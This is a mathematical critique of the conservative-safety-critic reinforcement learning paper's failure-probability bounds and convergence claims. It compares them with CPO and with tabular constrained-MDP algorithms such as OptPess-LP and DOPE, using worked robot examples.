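The update for λ in the CSC paper's appendix has the opposite sign to the ordinary Lagrangian rule. Implemented as written, it would reduce the penalty when the robot falls too often. The sign is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the objective from which Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive the rule.

The printed update rule for the multiplier λ averages the estimated cost advantage, Â_C, over actions from the old policy. A policy's cost advantage averages to zero over its own actions. If Â_C is the old policy's advantage, λ therefore responds only to the measured failure rate, as in the classic Lagrangian update, and the critic's pessimism affects it only indirectly. With the paper's step size of 0.04, a failure rate of 13% against a limit of 3% would raise λ by 0.004 per update, and the weight on cost in the policy gradient by 0.4.

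### How CSC differs from CPO

CSC's policy update is based on the constrained problem in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). The algorithm in that paper, CPO, has the same trust region and the same form of cost constraint, but uses an ordinary estimate of the cost advantage. CPO computes this estimate from fresh episodes under the current policy, whereas CSC trains its critic on the replay buffer. CPO also has no filter, so the robot carries out every action the policy selects.

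CSC carries the multiplier λ over from one update to the next and adjusts it gradually, whereas CPO calculates a new one for each update. To do this, CPO approximates the reward and the cost as linear functions around the current policy, then finds the multiplier that makes the next step satisfy the cost limit. If the predicted cost is still too high, CPO shortens the step. If no policy in the trust region can meet the limit, it ignores reward for that update and moves in the direction that reduces cost fastest.

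Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a method that used the same trust region but carried its multiplier over from one update to the next. That method is close to CSC's policy update without the pessimistic critic. CPO kept the cost near its limit through most of training, while the other method often overshot or overcorrected. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle but incurred cost outside a safe strip. With the other method, the robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350. Its cost then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. In two simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the return.

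These results suggest that CSC's multiplier enforces the limit less effectively than CPO's calculation. If CSC has fewer failures than CPO, the critic and the filter are the likely reasons. The evidence is indirect, because Achiam and colleagues did not test all-or-nothing failures that end the episode, and they tried only two step sizes for the multiplier they compared with CPO.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the difference another way, saying that CPO replaces the failure constraint with a first-order approximation and assumes a continuous cost, while CSC avoids the approximation and can therefore learn from a binary failure signal. Neither contrast is as sharp as they suggest. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the predicted cost in CPO's constraint matches the true cost and its gradient at the current policy, so it is already a first-order approximation.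 CSC starts from the same kind of prediction, and its derivation also uses a linear approximation to compute the policy step.

CPO's original experiments also used binary costs. The cost was 1 for each step outside the strip in the circle tasks, and 1 for each bomb touched in the gathering tasks. In most of the experiments, Achiam and colleagues smoothed this signal by adding a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps. The simplest gathering task had a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode, and CPO still tracked it almost exactly without smoothing. But those episodes lasted only 15 steps, so the algorithm did not have to trace a failure back through hundreds of earlier actions.

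The smoothing term is also pessimistic, since it adds a non-negative amount to the true cost. Unlike CSC's penalty, it does not depend on how far the policy has moved from the data. Achiam and colleagues found that the term almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

Exaggerated cost estimates did not always make CPO safer. In the more complex tasks, one way of estimating cost advantages greatly overstated how steeply cost changed with the policy, which led to unsafe steps, probably because CPO also overestimated how much each correction would help. If the robot must cut its failure rate by 0.02 and the estimated slope is twice the true one, CPO will stop at a step that cuts it by only 0.01. The same error should do less lasting harm in CSC, because its multiplier would keep rising while measured failures stayed above the limit.

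## The claimed bounds on the probability of failure

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also claim a bound on CSC's probability of failure after every policy update. To derive it, they first limit the failure rate predicted for a new policy (Lemma 1), then add an allowance for errors in that prediction (Theorem 1).

Lemma 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − ω:

V_C(old) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ)

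The left side is the old policy's true failure rate plus the change predicted from the true cost advantage, which is averaged over the states that the old policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there. On the right, ζ is the sampling error, the amount by which the measured failure rate may fall short of the true one. The overestimation Δ is the average amount by which the learned cost advantage exceeds the true one. The predicted failure rate is therefore at most the limit plus the sampling error, minus a term for the overestimation. ω is the small probability that the sampling error is larger than assumed.

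Theorem 1 bounds the new policy's actual probability of failure, with the same confidence:

V_C(new) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

The last term allows for the new policy reaching states that the old one rarely visited. To find ε_C, take the average true cost advantage of the new policy's actions in each state, ignore its sign, and pick the largest value over all states. (It is unrelated to the execution threshold ε.)

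### From the filter to Lemma 1

The proof starts from the condition for an action to pass the filter:

Q_C(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · (χ − V̂_C)

The learned cost advantage Â_C obeys the same limit, since an action's extra risk cannot exceed its whole risk. Dividing by 1 − γ and moving the measured failure rate V̂_C to the left gives:

V̂_C + Â_C(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ χ

Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that if this holds for every action, it also holds for the average. They then replace the measured failure rate with the true rate minus ζ, and the learned advantage with the true advantage plus Δ. Rearranging gives Lemma 1.

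Suppose the limit is 3%, the robot fell in 2% of its last episodes, and the learned advantage averages 0.0001. The predicted failure rate is then 3%. If the critic has overestimated the advantage by 0.00004, the true advantage is 0.00006 and the prediction drops to 2.6%. If the old policy's true failure rate was also 2.3% rather than the observed 2%, ζ is 0.003 and the prediction rises from 2.6% to 2.9%.

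The sampling error can be much larger than in this example. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, allows an error of about 0.12 for 100 episodes and ω = 0.05. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 15,000 episodes.

The formula for ζ in Lemma 1 divides by the number of samples N, whereas the proof of Theorem 3 divides by √N. The error of an average usually shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Dividing by N is about right when the robot never falls. Going from 100 to 200 episodes without a fall halves the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, from about 3% to about 1.5%. Even without a fall, an epoch of 100 episodes leaves an uncertainty as large as the limit of 0.03.

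The confidence level 1 − ω also applies to each update separately. With ω = 0.05, the sampling error could exceed its bound in about 50 of 1,000 updates. This is easy to fix, because lowering ω to 0.00005 gives 95% confidence for all 1,000 updates together and less than doubles Hoeffding's bound.

### From Lemma 1 to Theorem 1

Lemma 1 averages over the states that the old policy visits. If the new policy lunges more often, the robot will be off balance more often, and it may handle those states badly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues allow for this with an inequality from earlier work on trust regions, including CPO:

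V_C(new) ≤ V_C(old) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) + 2γ · ε_C · E[TV] / (1 − γ)²

TV, the total variation distance between the two policies in a state, is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. If one policy lunges 50% of the time and the other 55%, and both otherwise take a careful step, TV is 0.05.

The trust region limits KL divergence rather than total variation (TV), but by Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2). So if the average KL divergence is at most δ, the average TV is at most √(δ/2). Substituting this value gives the last term of Theorem 1, and Lemma 1 bounds the other two terms.

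As Bharadhwaj and colleagues note, this derivation works for graded costs as well as binary ones, although with a graded cost V_C is an expected total cost rather than a probability.

### The bound at the paper's own settings

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments. With these values, Theorem 1 becomes:

V_C(new) ≤ χ + ζ − 100 · Δ + 1,400 · ε_C

The factor of 1,400 is so large because small changes to the policy can add up over an episode. With δ = 0.01, the average TV can be as high as 0.07, so the new policy may act differently at about one step in 14. At that rate, it would almost certainly act differently at least once within the discount factor's effective horizon of about a hundred steps. The inequality covers the worst case, in which one different action leads to states where every later step adds ε_C to the risk.

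Suppose in one state a careful step has a risk of 0.05 and a lunge 0.10, and an update raises the policy's probability of lunging from 50% to 55%. The KL divergence is about 0.005, well within the trust region. The new policy's average cost advantage in that state is 0.0025, so ε_C is at least 0.0025 and the last term is at least 3.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so an upper bound this large doesn't restrict it. To keep the term below 0.03, ε_C would have to be below about 0.00002.

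Because ε_C depends on the new policy, the algorithm cannot compute it before the update. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a worst case of ε_C = 2, which makes the last term about 2,800. The bound then falls below χ only if Δ exceeds about 28. But they cap the critic's estimates at 1. If the estimates also stay above 0, both the learned and the true advantages lie between −1 and 1, and Δ cannot exceed 2.

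The worst case is looser than necessary, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Even with ε_C = 1, the required Δ is about 14.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues convert the requirement on Δ into a minimum for the conservatism weight α. Without the terms for sampling error, the minimum is about 28/D, where D measures the difference between two successive policies. A KL divergence of 0.01 corresponds to a D of about 0.02, so α would have to exceed 1,400. They set α to 0.5 and tried values from 0.05 to 5.

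Removing the cap on the critic would not help, because Lemma 1 limits Δ. The lemma requires the learned advantage to average at most (1 − γ)(χ − V̂_C), which is at most 0.0003 when χ = 0.03. The true advantage cannot average less than about −0.07, because the trust region keeps the two policies similar and risks lie between 0 and 1. The difference between the two averages is therefore at most about 0.07, far short of 28. At these settings, no value of α can satisfy both the lemma and the condition that would bring the bound below χ.

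Without credit for overestimation, the trust region would have to be extremely small. The table gives the values of δ that would keep the last term below 0.03 under three assumptions about ε_C:

| Assumption about ε_C | Last term at δ = 0.01 | δ needed for a term below 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's worst case, ε_C = 2 | 2,800 | about 10⁻¹² |
| The largest possible value, ε_C = 1 | 1,400 | about 5 × 10⁻¹² |
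| KL limit holds in every state, so ε_C ≤ √(δ/2) | 99 | about 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

With δ near 10⁻¹², an update could change fewer than one action in a million. The last row makes the stronger assumption that the KL limit holds in every state, whereas CSC limits only the average KL divergence. Under that assumption, TV in every state and ε_C would both be at most 0.07, but the required δ would still be about 3,300 times smaller than the one in the experiments.

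### Gaps in the proof

The filter checks the actions the robot carries out, but Lemma 1 averages over unfiltered actions from the new policy. Suppose the critic estimates a risk of 0.0001 for the careful step and 0.30 for the lunge, and the threshold is 0.0003. The robot then takes only careful steps, even if its policy proposes a lunge half the time. If an update raises the probability of lunging to 55%, the learned advantage averages about 0.015 in that state. At that average, the predicted failure rate would rise by 1.5, even though every action the robot took had passed the filter.

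The proof would not need the filter if each update solved CSC's constrained problem exactly, as Theorem 1 assumes. The new policy would then satisfy the condition on the learned advantage. In practice, CSC approximates the solution with a multiplier and checks the KL limit before accepting a step. If it also rejected steps with a predicted failure rate above χ, it would close this gap between the theorem and the algorithm.

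Treating the filter as part of the policy would not close the gap, because the trust region limits changes only to the unfiltered policy. Suppose an update moves the critic's estimate for the lunge from just above the threshold to just below it. The robot may go from never lunging to lunging half the time, even though the unfiltered policy has not changed. The KL divergence between the two filtered policies is about 0.69, nearly 70 times the limit.

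The filter also affects the measured failure rate. CSC counts falls in filtered episodes, but Lemma 1 requires the failure rate of the unfiltered policy. If a policy would fall in 10% of episodes without the filter and falls in 2% with it, the measured rate approaches 2% as the robot attempts more episodes. ζ has to include the difference of 0.08, so it no longer shrinks as N grows.

The threshold also depends on the failure rate of the previous epoch. Suppose the robot never falls in one epoch and falls in 2% of episodes in the next. During the second epoch the threshold is still 0.0003, so actions with an advantage of up to 0.0003 can pass. Adding the effect of a 0.0003 advantage to the new failure rate gives a predicted failure rate of 5%, above the limit of 3%.

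Whenever CSC resorts to an action above the threshold, the inequality that the proof starts from is false for that step, so the proof fails. This is most likely after an epoch with too many falls, when a guarantee would matter most, because the threshold is then negative.

A method can offer a stronger guarantee if it starts with a safe policy to fall back on. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a conservative policy learned from past data or a simulator, and returns to it when a model of the environment indicates that exploring is too risky. They claim to prove that this method stays safe throughout learning. CSC assumes no such policy, so it can only fall back on the sampled action that looks least risky.

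### When the overestimation is negative

Δ has to be positive for the critic's pessimism to lower the bound. Bharadhwaj and colleagues define Δ in the main text as an average over the old policy's actions, but the proof of Lemma 1 needs an average over the new policy's actions. The difference matters because the conservative penalty can lower the estimated risk of an action that the old policy no longer takes, and the new policy may take that action again.

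In the earlier example of a policy that always takes the careful step, the critic estimated about 0.056 for the careful step, whose target was 0.05, and 0.05 for the lunge, whose target was 0.10. If the targets are accurate, the true cost advantage of lunging is 0.05, but the learned advantage is about −0.006.

Suppose a policy update makes the robot lunge 0.5% of the time, which is within the trust region. If every state were like this one, Δ would be about −0.00028. Dividing by 1 − γ gives −0.028. The bound subtracts this amount, so it rises by 0.028, almost as much as the whole limit of 0.03.

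Errors in the neural network can also make Δ negative. Early in training, a critic that has seen no falls may output values near 0 for every action. A lunge then looks safe even if its true advantage is large. Lemma 1 still holds algebraically if Δ includes this error, but the designer cannot calculate Δ without knowing the true risks. Treating Δ as positive assumes that the conservative penalty outweighs the network's errors.

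### Discounted and actual failure rates

Bharadhwaj and colleagues define V_C as the undiscounted probability of failure, but the inequality behind Theorem 1 applies to values discounted by γ. In the earlier example of a robot equally likely to fall at any of 500 steps, the discounted risk was about a fifth of the actual failure rate. If that discounted risk equaled a limit of 0.03, the robot would fall in about 15% of episodes.

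The proof combines an undiscounted measured failure rate with a discounted cost advantage. Using the undiscounted rate for the old policy is cautious because it is higher. But the conclusion covers only the new policy's discounted risk, whereas CSC's limit is meant for the share of episodes that end in failure.

### What the authors concede

Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback violates the guarantee early in training, when the critic's estimates are inaccurate. They say the guarantee held for most of training in their experiments. Even if failure rates stayed below the limit in those experiments, the proof would still be missing steps.

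The paper also reports failures with χ = 0, the strictest possible limit. It attributes them to the neural network's errors, which are large early in training and which the theory cannot account for precisely. Another reason is the threshold, which at χ = 0 is 0 if the previous epoch had no falls and negative otherwise. Any action with a positive estimated risk fails the test, so the fallback chooses many of the robot's actions.

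They add that the theory bounds the probability of failures rather than their number. Without further assumptions, they expect CSC to fail in tasks that are hard to solve at all, such as when the robot is unstable. They suggest starting with easier tasks, where safety is simpler to achieve, and gradually increasing the difficulty.

They also accept that although a much larger α would in principle improve the bound by increasing Δ, it is impractical because the critic may reject every action. The algorithm would then rely on the fallback that breaks the proof.

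The paper's wording is more cautious in some versions than in others. In the abstract on the ICLR conference website, Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that the safety constraints "are satisfied with high probability during training". In the published abstract, they write that the constraints "are likely to be satisfied with high probability", and "convergence guarantees" becomes "convergence bounds". One preprint version has the softer phrase about constraints but keeps "guarantees". In its introduction, they also promise "safety guarantees throughout training", but in the published paper they promise only bounds on the probability of failures.

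The published wording is closer to what the proof supports, but the abstract still says the method can "provably upper bound" the likelihood of failures at every training iteration. With the published settings, that bound is well above 1.

### Cumulative failures

A bound on each policy's failure rate doesn't by itself keep the total number of failures low. At a constant rate of 3%, a robot would be expected to fall 300 times in 10,000 episodes and 3,000 times in 100,000. Theorem 3 addresses the total by making the limit stricter as training continues:

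χ_t = c / √t

Here t is the episode number and c is a constant. Under this schedule, Bharadhwaj and colleagues claim that the cumulative number of failures grows no faster than √(|S| · |A| · T), up to a constant factor, where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions and T is the total number of steps. The number of failures would then grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average failure rate would approach zero.

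The proof adds up Theorem 1's bound over all episodes. The limits contribute c · (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + …), which is slightly less than 2c√k after k episodes. For 10,000 episodes and c = 1, the sum is about 198.5:

| Episodes completed | Limit at that point, with c = 1 | Sum of the limits so far | Sum with a constant limit of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 18.6 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 61.8 | 30 |
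| 10,000 | 0.01 | 198.5 | 300 |

With c = 1, the limit for the first episode is 1, so the constraint allows a policy that is certain to fail. The shrinking limit permits a higher cumulative number of failures than a constant limit of 0.03 until roughly episode 4,300, and a lower one after that. With c = 0.03, the limits for 10,000 episodes would add up to only about 6, but the threshold would become much stricter. By episode 10,000, χ_t would be 0.0003, and a single fall in an epoch of 100 episodes would make the threshold negative.

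These sums exclude the other terms in Theorem 1. The proof of Theorem 3 drops both the credit for overestimation and the term for policy changes, which is valid only if the total credit over all updates is at least as large as the total policy-change term. Otherwise a positive amount may remain for each update, and the total could grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Theorem 3 therefore depends on the same kind of condition on Δ as Theorem 1, and the paper's settings cannot satisfy Theorem 1's condition.

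The sampling error also means different things in the two theorems. It is the error in a measured failure rate in Theorem 1, but in Theorem 3 Bharadhwaj and colleagues replace it with a quantity based on how many times the agent has taken each action in each state, without deriving one from the other. They also assume one training update per episode, whereas CSC collects several episodes before each policy update.

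Counting visits makes sense if the agent has a limited number of states and actions. Suppose there are 1,000 states and 10 actions, and the agent completes 10,000 episodes of 500 steps. Then √(1,000 × 10 × 5,000,000) is about 224,000, more than 20 times the number of episodes. Since an episode can contain at most one failure, the bound doesn't rule out any possible number of failures. With a constant factor of 1, it would drop below the number of episodes only after 5 million episodes.

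Part of this looseness comes from replacing the fraction of an episode spent on an action with the number of times the agent took it. Keeping the fraction would divide the figure by roughly the length of an episode, bringing it to about 450. The bound would then be informative for this small table, if the other conditions held.

The robots in the experiments have continuous states and actions, so the agent almost never visits the same state-action pair twice. The simulated quadruped has 18 degrees of freedom, which include its joint angles and the tilt of its body. Dividing each into ten ranges would produce 10¹⁸ states, before counting speeds or actions. A neural network can generalise between similar states, but the proof contains no measure of how well it does so. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also kept χ constant in the main experiments, so Theorem 3 does not cover the version of the algorithm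 they tested there.

In the published paper, Bharadhwaj and colleagues interpret Theorem 3 as showing that CSC converges to a policy that never fails. Even if the proof were complete, it would show only that total failures grow like √T, which means the average failure rate approaches zero. The robot could still fall occasionally at any stage.

### The theorem as a guide to design

There appears to be no correction or published reply. The best defence of Theorem 1 is that it correctly identifies several causes of failure, even though it greatly exaggerates how much harm a policy change can do. The inequality has to hold in the worst environment consistent with a given policy change, and most environments are milder. Achiam and colleagues' bound for CPO contains the same policy-change term, yet in their experiments CPO stayed near its cost limit through most of training. An algorithm can therefore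 perform well even if its bound is too loose to certify the next policy as safe.

A designer can halve the policy-change term by reducing δ by a factor of four, though this slows the updates. Collecting more episodes before each update reduces the sampling error. The designer can also set the algorithm's limit below the acceptable failure rate. If 5% is acceptable and the measured rate may be 2 percentage points too low, a limit of 3% leaves room for that error, though not for harmful policy changes.

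The discount γ has a large effect because the policy-change term contains 1/(1 − γ)². Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.90 reduces the factor of 1,400 to about 13. But the critic would then give a fall 20 steps ahead only about 12% of the weight of an immediate one. A lower γ suits tasks where mistakes cause failures quickly. For a robot that stumbles long before it falls, the bound would improve mainly by ignoring later falls.

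Overestimating the risk of every action in a state by the same amount does not lower the bound in Theorem 1, because the error cancels in the cost advantage. The bound falls only when the critic overestimates how much riskier the new policy is than the old one.

With γ = 0.99, overestimating the average cost advantage by only 0.0001 gives a credit of 0.01, a third of the usual limit. This credit is negligible beside a policy-change term of 2,800, but it is a useful margin if the policy change actually has little effect.

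Designers can estimate that effect in a simulator by running the old and new policies without the filter and comparing their failure rates. They can also estimate Δ by starting many episodes from the same states, trying actions from the new policy, and comparing the resulting falls with the critic's predictions. If Δ is negative, the critic overstates the new policy's safety relative to the old one, and designers should not count the critic's pessimism as a safety margin.

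## What pessimism costs in exploration and return, in theory

A critic that overestimates risk will also reject some safe actions. The robot loses the reward those actions would have earned, and it may never collect evidence that the critic was wrong.

### How a veto keeps an error alive

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a detour or by a shortcut across gravel. The shortcut has a true risk of 0.01, but the critic estimates 0.20, and the filter rejects any action with an estimated risk above 0.05. The robot never takes the shortcut, so the buffer gains no data about it and the estimate stays at 0.20.

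If the shortcut would earn a return of 12 and the detour earns 10, the robot loses 2 in every episode, which adds up to 2,000 after 1,000 episodes. This total, measured against the best policy within the safety limit, is the robot's regret. Here it grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode stays at 2.

A little bad luck can cause such an error. If the robot tries the shortcut five times and falls once, its estimated risk is 0.20. With a true risk of 0.01, the robot falls at least once in five attempts about 5% of the time. Fifteen more attempts without a fall would lower the estimate to 0.05, which passes the filter. Those attempts would cause only 0.15 falls on average, but the filter prevents them.

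A conservative critic can make the same error without bad luck. With α = 0.05, if the policy proposes an action five times as often as it appears in the buffer, the penalty adds 0.20 to the action's estimated risk, raising an accurate estimate of 0.01 to 0.21.

An agent that is too optimistic about reward corrects its estimate by acting on it. If the agent expects a return of 15 from an unfamiliar route that earns 8, it takes the route, observes the lower return, and goes back to the detour after a few attempts. Many exploration algorithms therefore add a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions, an approach called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

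Pessimism about reward can be as persistent as the veto. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) analyses agents that choose whichever of two actions looks better from earlier data. With some probability, no agent ever tries the better action. The expected regret is at least that probability times the difference in reward times the number of choices. In the gravel example, a 5% chance of getting stuck and a loss of 2 per episode give an average regret of about 1,000 over 10,000 episodes.

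CSC's veto is less permanent than the one in the example. Its critic is a neural network, so experience with similar actions can change its risk estimate for the shortcut. The estimate can also drop if the robot learns to recover from a slip, because the Bellman targets for old transitions use the current policy's risk of failure from the next state onward.

The conservative penalty can also lift the veto, whatever the shortcut's true risk. It lowers the estimated risk if the policy comes to propose the shortcut less often than it appears in the buffer.

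### Theorem 2

Bharadhwaj and colleagues claim that the safety constraint only mildly slows learning. Their Theorem 2 compares the best return with the return after T policy updates:

best return − return after T updates ≤ log|A| / (ηT) + 1 / ((1 − γ)² T) + K · (sum of λ over the T updates) / (ηT)

where K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ) · γ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions and η is the learning rate of the policy. The terms without K come from an analysis of learning without constraints, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), and shrink in proportion to 1/T. The constraint adds the term with K.

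The proof covers a policy with a separate adjustable number for every action in every state, and it assumes that each update uses the advantages of all actions, including those the robot has never tried. It therefore leaves out exploration and cannot capture the loss in the gravel example. The bound is also infinite for a robot with continuous motor commands, because |A| is infinite. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say equivalent results hold with function approximation, but do not derive any for CSC.

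The proof also assumes that every update raises the return. This is reasonable without a constraint, since *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that exact updates with a small enough learning rate steadily improve the return. But a constrained update sometimes has to give up reward for safety. In the earlier policy-gradient example, the penalty for cost made lunging less likely even though lunging earned more reward, so the update lowered the return.

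The mistake is in the step of the proof that replaces the new policy's average cost advantage with the old policy's, which is zero. If the update makes the policy safer, the new average is below zero and the inequality can fail.

### The claim that the multiplier only decreases

Bharadhwaj and colleagues bound the term with K by arguing that λ "strictly decreases" during training, so its sum has an upper bound. Their algorithm does not guarantee that λ decreases. The ordinary Lagrangian rule raises λ whenever the robot fails more often than the limit allows, and the rule printed in their appendix, which has the opposite sign, raises it whenever the robot fails less often than that.

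The term would not vanish even if the multiplier only decreased. If λ fell towards 0.05 and stayed there, the sum would grow by about 0.05 with every update, so after division by T the term would approach 0.05 · K/η. With the paper's settings K can be about 5,600, and with η = 1 the term would approach 280. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the discounted return can't exceed 100, so the bound would be vacuous.

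According to the abstract, CSC's convergence is "no worse asymptotically than standard RL". Theorem 2 supports this only if the average of λ approaches zero. That can happen if the highest-reward policy is already safe. But if a safe policy has to give up some reward, λ normally has to stay positive to keep the policy safe.

### A negative price for safety

In the appendix, Bharadhwaj and colleagues remark that the constraint's term can be negative, which would mean that the constraint speeds up learning. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.05 and no sampling error, they find that this happens for any δ above 10⁻⁸, a millionth of the value they used in their experiments.

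The explanation is in the proof, where the factor multiplying the sum of λ is initially:

2 · ( χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) )

They then assume that α is large enough for Theorem 1 to keep failures below χ, which requires an overestimation Δ of about 28. Substituting 28 gives a factor of about −5,600. The published K has a plus sign in front of the large term, so it is about +5,600. Replacing a number with a larger one keeps an upper bound valid, but here it hides the odd negative factor.

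Taken literally, the negative factor leads to a contradiction. With two actions and η = 1, the whole bound drops below zero once the values of λ add up to about 1.8, which takes 36 updates at λ = 0.05. The policy would then get a higher return than the best possible policy. The contradiction comes from the assumption about Δ, since 28 is far above Δ's maximum of 2.

Without credit for overestimation or sampling error, the factor is 2χ, or 0.06 for a limit of 0.03, which is far more plausible than 5,600 or −5,600. This factor shrinks as the limit gets stricter, which undermines how Bharadhwaj and colleagues read Theorem 2. They conclude that a stricter limit slows convergence because K grows as χ shrinks, but K grows only because the proof replaces 2χ with the larger number 2 − χ. A stricter limit may still slow learning by keeping λ high, and they did observe slower learning at stricter limits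 in their experiments.

The bound on lost return also keeps falling as α grows, because a larger α increases Δ. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that in practice a very large α would stop execution altogether, and training would take "infinite wall clock time". The bound would still imply faster learning, even though a robot that never moves earns no reward.

### Optimistic reward with pessimistic cost

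Other researchers have studied how much caution hurts performance in tabular problems, which have a limited number of states and actions, so an algorithm can count how often it has tried each action in each state and calculate how wrong its estimates might be. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses these counts to combine optimism about reward with pessimism about cost.

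Their algorithm OptPess-LP starts with a policy that the designer knows to be strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost is below the limit rather than at it. Before each episode, the algorithm:

- estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from past episodes
- raises both the reward and the cost of each action by a margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state
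- finds the policies whose raised cost is within the limit
- runs the one with the highest raised reward.

In the gravel example, suppose the limit is 0.05, the designer knows the detour has a risk of 0.01, and the pessimistic estimate for the shortcut is 0.20. A policy that takes the shortcut in a fraction p of episodes has an estimated risk of 0.01 · (1 − p) + 0.20 · p. This estimate stays within the limit if p is at most about 0.21, so the robot can try the shortcut in roughly one episode in five.

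As the robot gathers data, the margin shrinks. When the pessimistic estimate reaches 0.10, the robot can take the shortcut in 44% of episodes, and at 0.05 it can take it every time. The error no longer prevents its own correction, because the limit applies to the policy's average risk and so allows the robot to take the shortcut in some episodes. CSC's filter tests each action separately, so it would reject the shortcut at estimates of both 0.20 and 0.10.

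The bonus for reward has to be larger than the margin for cost. At first, the agent can safely follow the best policy only part of the time and follows the safe policy otherwise. The bonus must make this mixture look at least as good as the best policy really is. Liu and colleagues make the bonus 1 + 4H/(τ − c⁰) times as large as the margin, where H is the number of steps per episode, τ is the cost limit and c⁰ is the safe policy's cost. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also scales its bonus by H/(τ − c⁰).

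With high probability, every policy that OptPess-LP runs stays within the limit, and after K episodes its regret is at most of the order of:

H³ / (τ − c⁰) · √( |S|³ · |A| · K )

ignoring logarithms and terms that do not grow with K. Because of the square root, four times as many episodes only double the bound on regret, so the average loss per episode halves. Halving the slack doubles the bound.

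Zero violation means only that each policy's expected cost is within the limit, so the robot can still fall.

### The price of caution in practice

At first, the margins are so large that even the safe policy may look unsafe. OptPess-LP therefore runs the safe policy until that policy's pessimistic cost drops far enough below the limit. Regret grows linearly during this phase, as it does under a permanent veto, but Liu and colleagues prove that the number of episodes in the phase does not grow with K, apart from logarithmic factors.

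In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found it so pessimistic that it kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds a further kind of optimism by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. This reduces the regret bound by a factor of √|S| and still keeps every policy within the limit with high probability.

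DOPE and OptPess-LP were both tested on a simulated media player that can use a fast connection to keep its buffer from running empty. Each episode had ten steps and a limit of five uses of the fast connection, and the safe policy used it once on average. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then with the square root of the number of episodes, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly. An algorithm without pessimism about cost reached square-root growth soonest, but it significantly exceeded the limit during learning.

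In theory, DOPE also has a long opening phase, on the order of |S|² · |A| · H⁴ divided by the square of the slack. For the media player's 21 states and two actions, this is about 550,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. These guarantees are sound in a way that CSC's is not, but they would be hard to use on a physical robot.

### Learning without a known safe policy

Liu and colleagues also analyse the case in which the designer knows the cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, uses a multiplier and a limit that starts stricter than necessary and gradually relaxes towards the real one. Regret again grows like √K, and the total violation, most of which occurs in early episodes, stays below a constant however long training lasts.

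Policies below the limit offset those above it in this total, so if one policy exceeds the limit by 0.02 and the next is 0.02 below it, the violation is zero. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) similarly notes that "zero violation" in an earlier result refers to an expected total, not to safety at every step.

A stricter measure adds up every violation without letting safer episodes offset it. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) proves that this total stays constant, up to logarithmic factors, if training is long enough. The regret, also measured without offsets, may grow as fast as T^(5/6), where T is the number of episodes. Over 10,000 episodes, T^(5/6) is about 2,150, compared with 100 for √T.

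When constraints apply to each step, safe steps also cannot offset violations at other steps. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) shows that any algorithm that keeps its expected regret below a fixed fraction of the maximum in every problem will, in some problem, have a total violation that grows at least like √(|S| · T), where |S| is the number of states and T the number of steps. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) allows violations during exploration and proves that total violation and regret both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, assuming only that a safe policy exists.

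Recent work has also extended the guarantee of zero violation. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) covers problems that a linear model can describe, which can have too many states to list in a table. Its algorithm runs the known safe policy only a logarithmic number of times. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study agents with several competing rewards. The agents' shortfall from the best safe trade-off shrinks like 1/√T over T episodes.

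| Work | What the designer must know | Bound on lost return | Bound on violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy | Regret of order √K | Zero |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some strictly safe policy | Regret of order √K | Constant, with cancellation |
| Bura and colleagues | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Regret of order √K | Zero |
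| *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* | A safe policy | Regret grows more slowly than K | Zero |
| Li and colleagues, main algorithms | A strictly safe policy and its costs | Gap of order 1/√T | Zero |
| Li and colleagues, weakest assumptions | That a strictly safe policy exists | Not compared here | Constant |
| *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* | That a safe policy exists | Regret grows more slowly than K | Grows more slowly than K |

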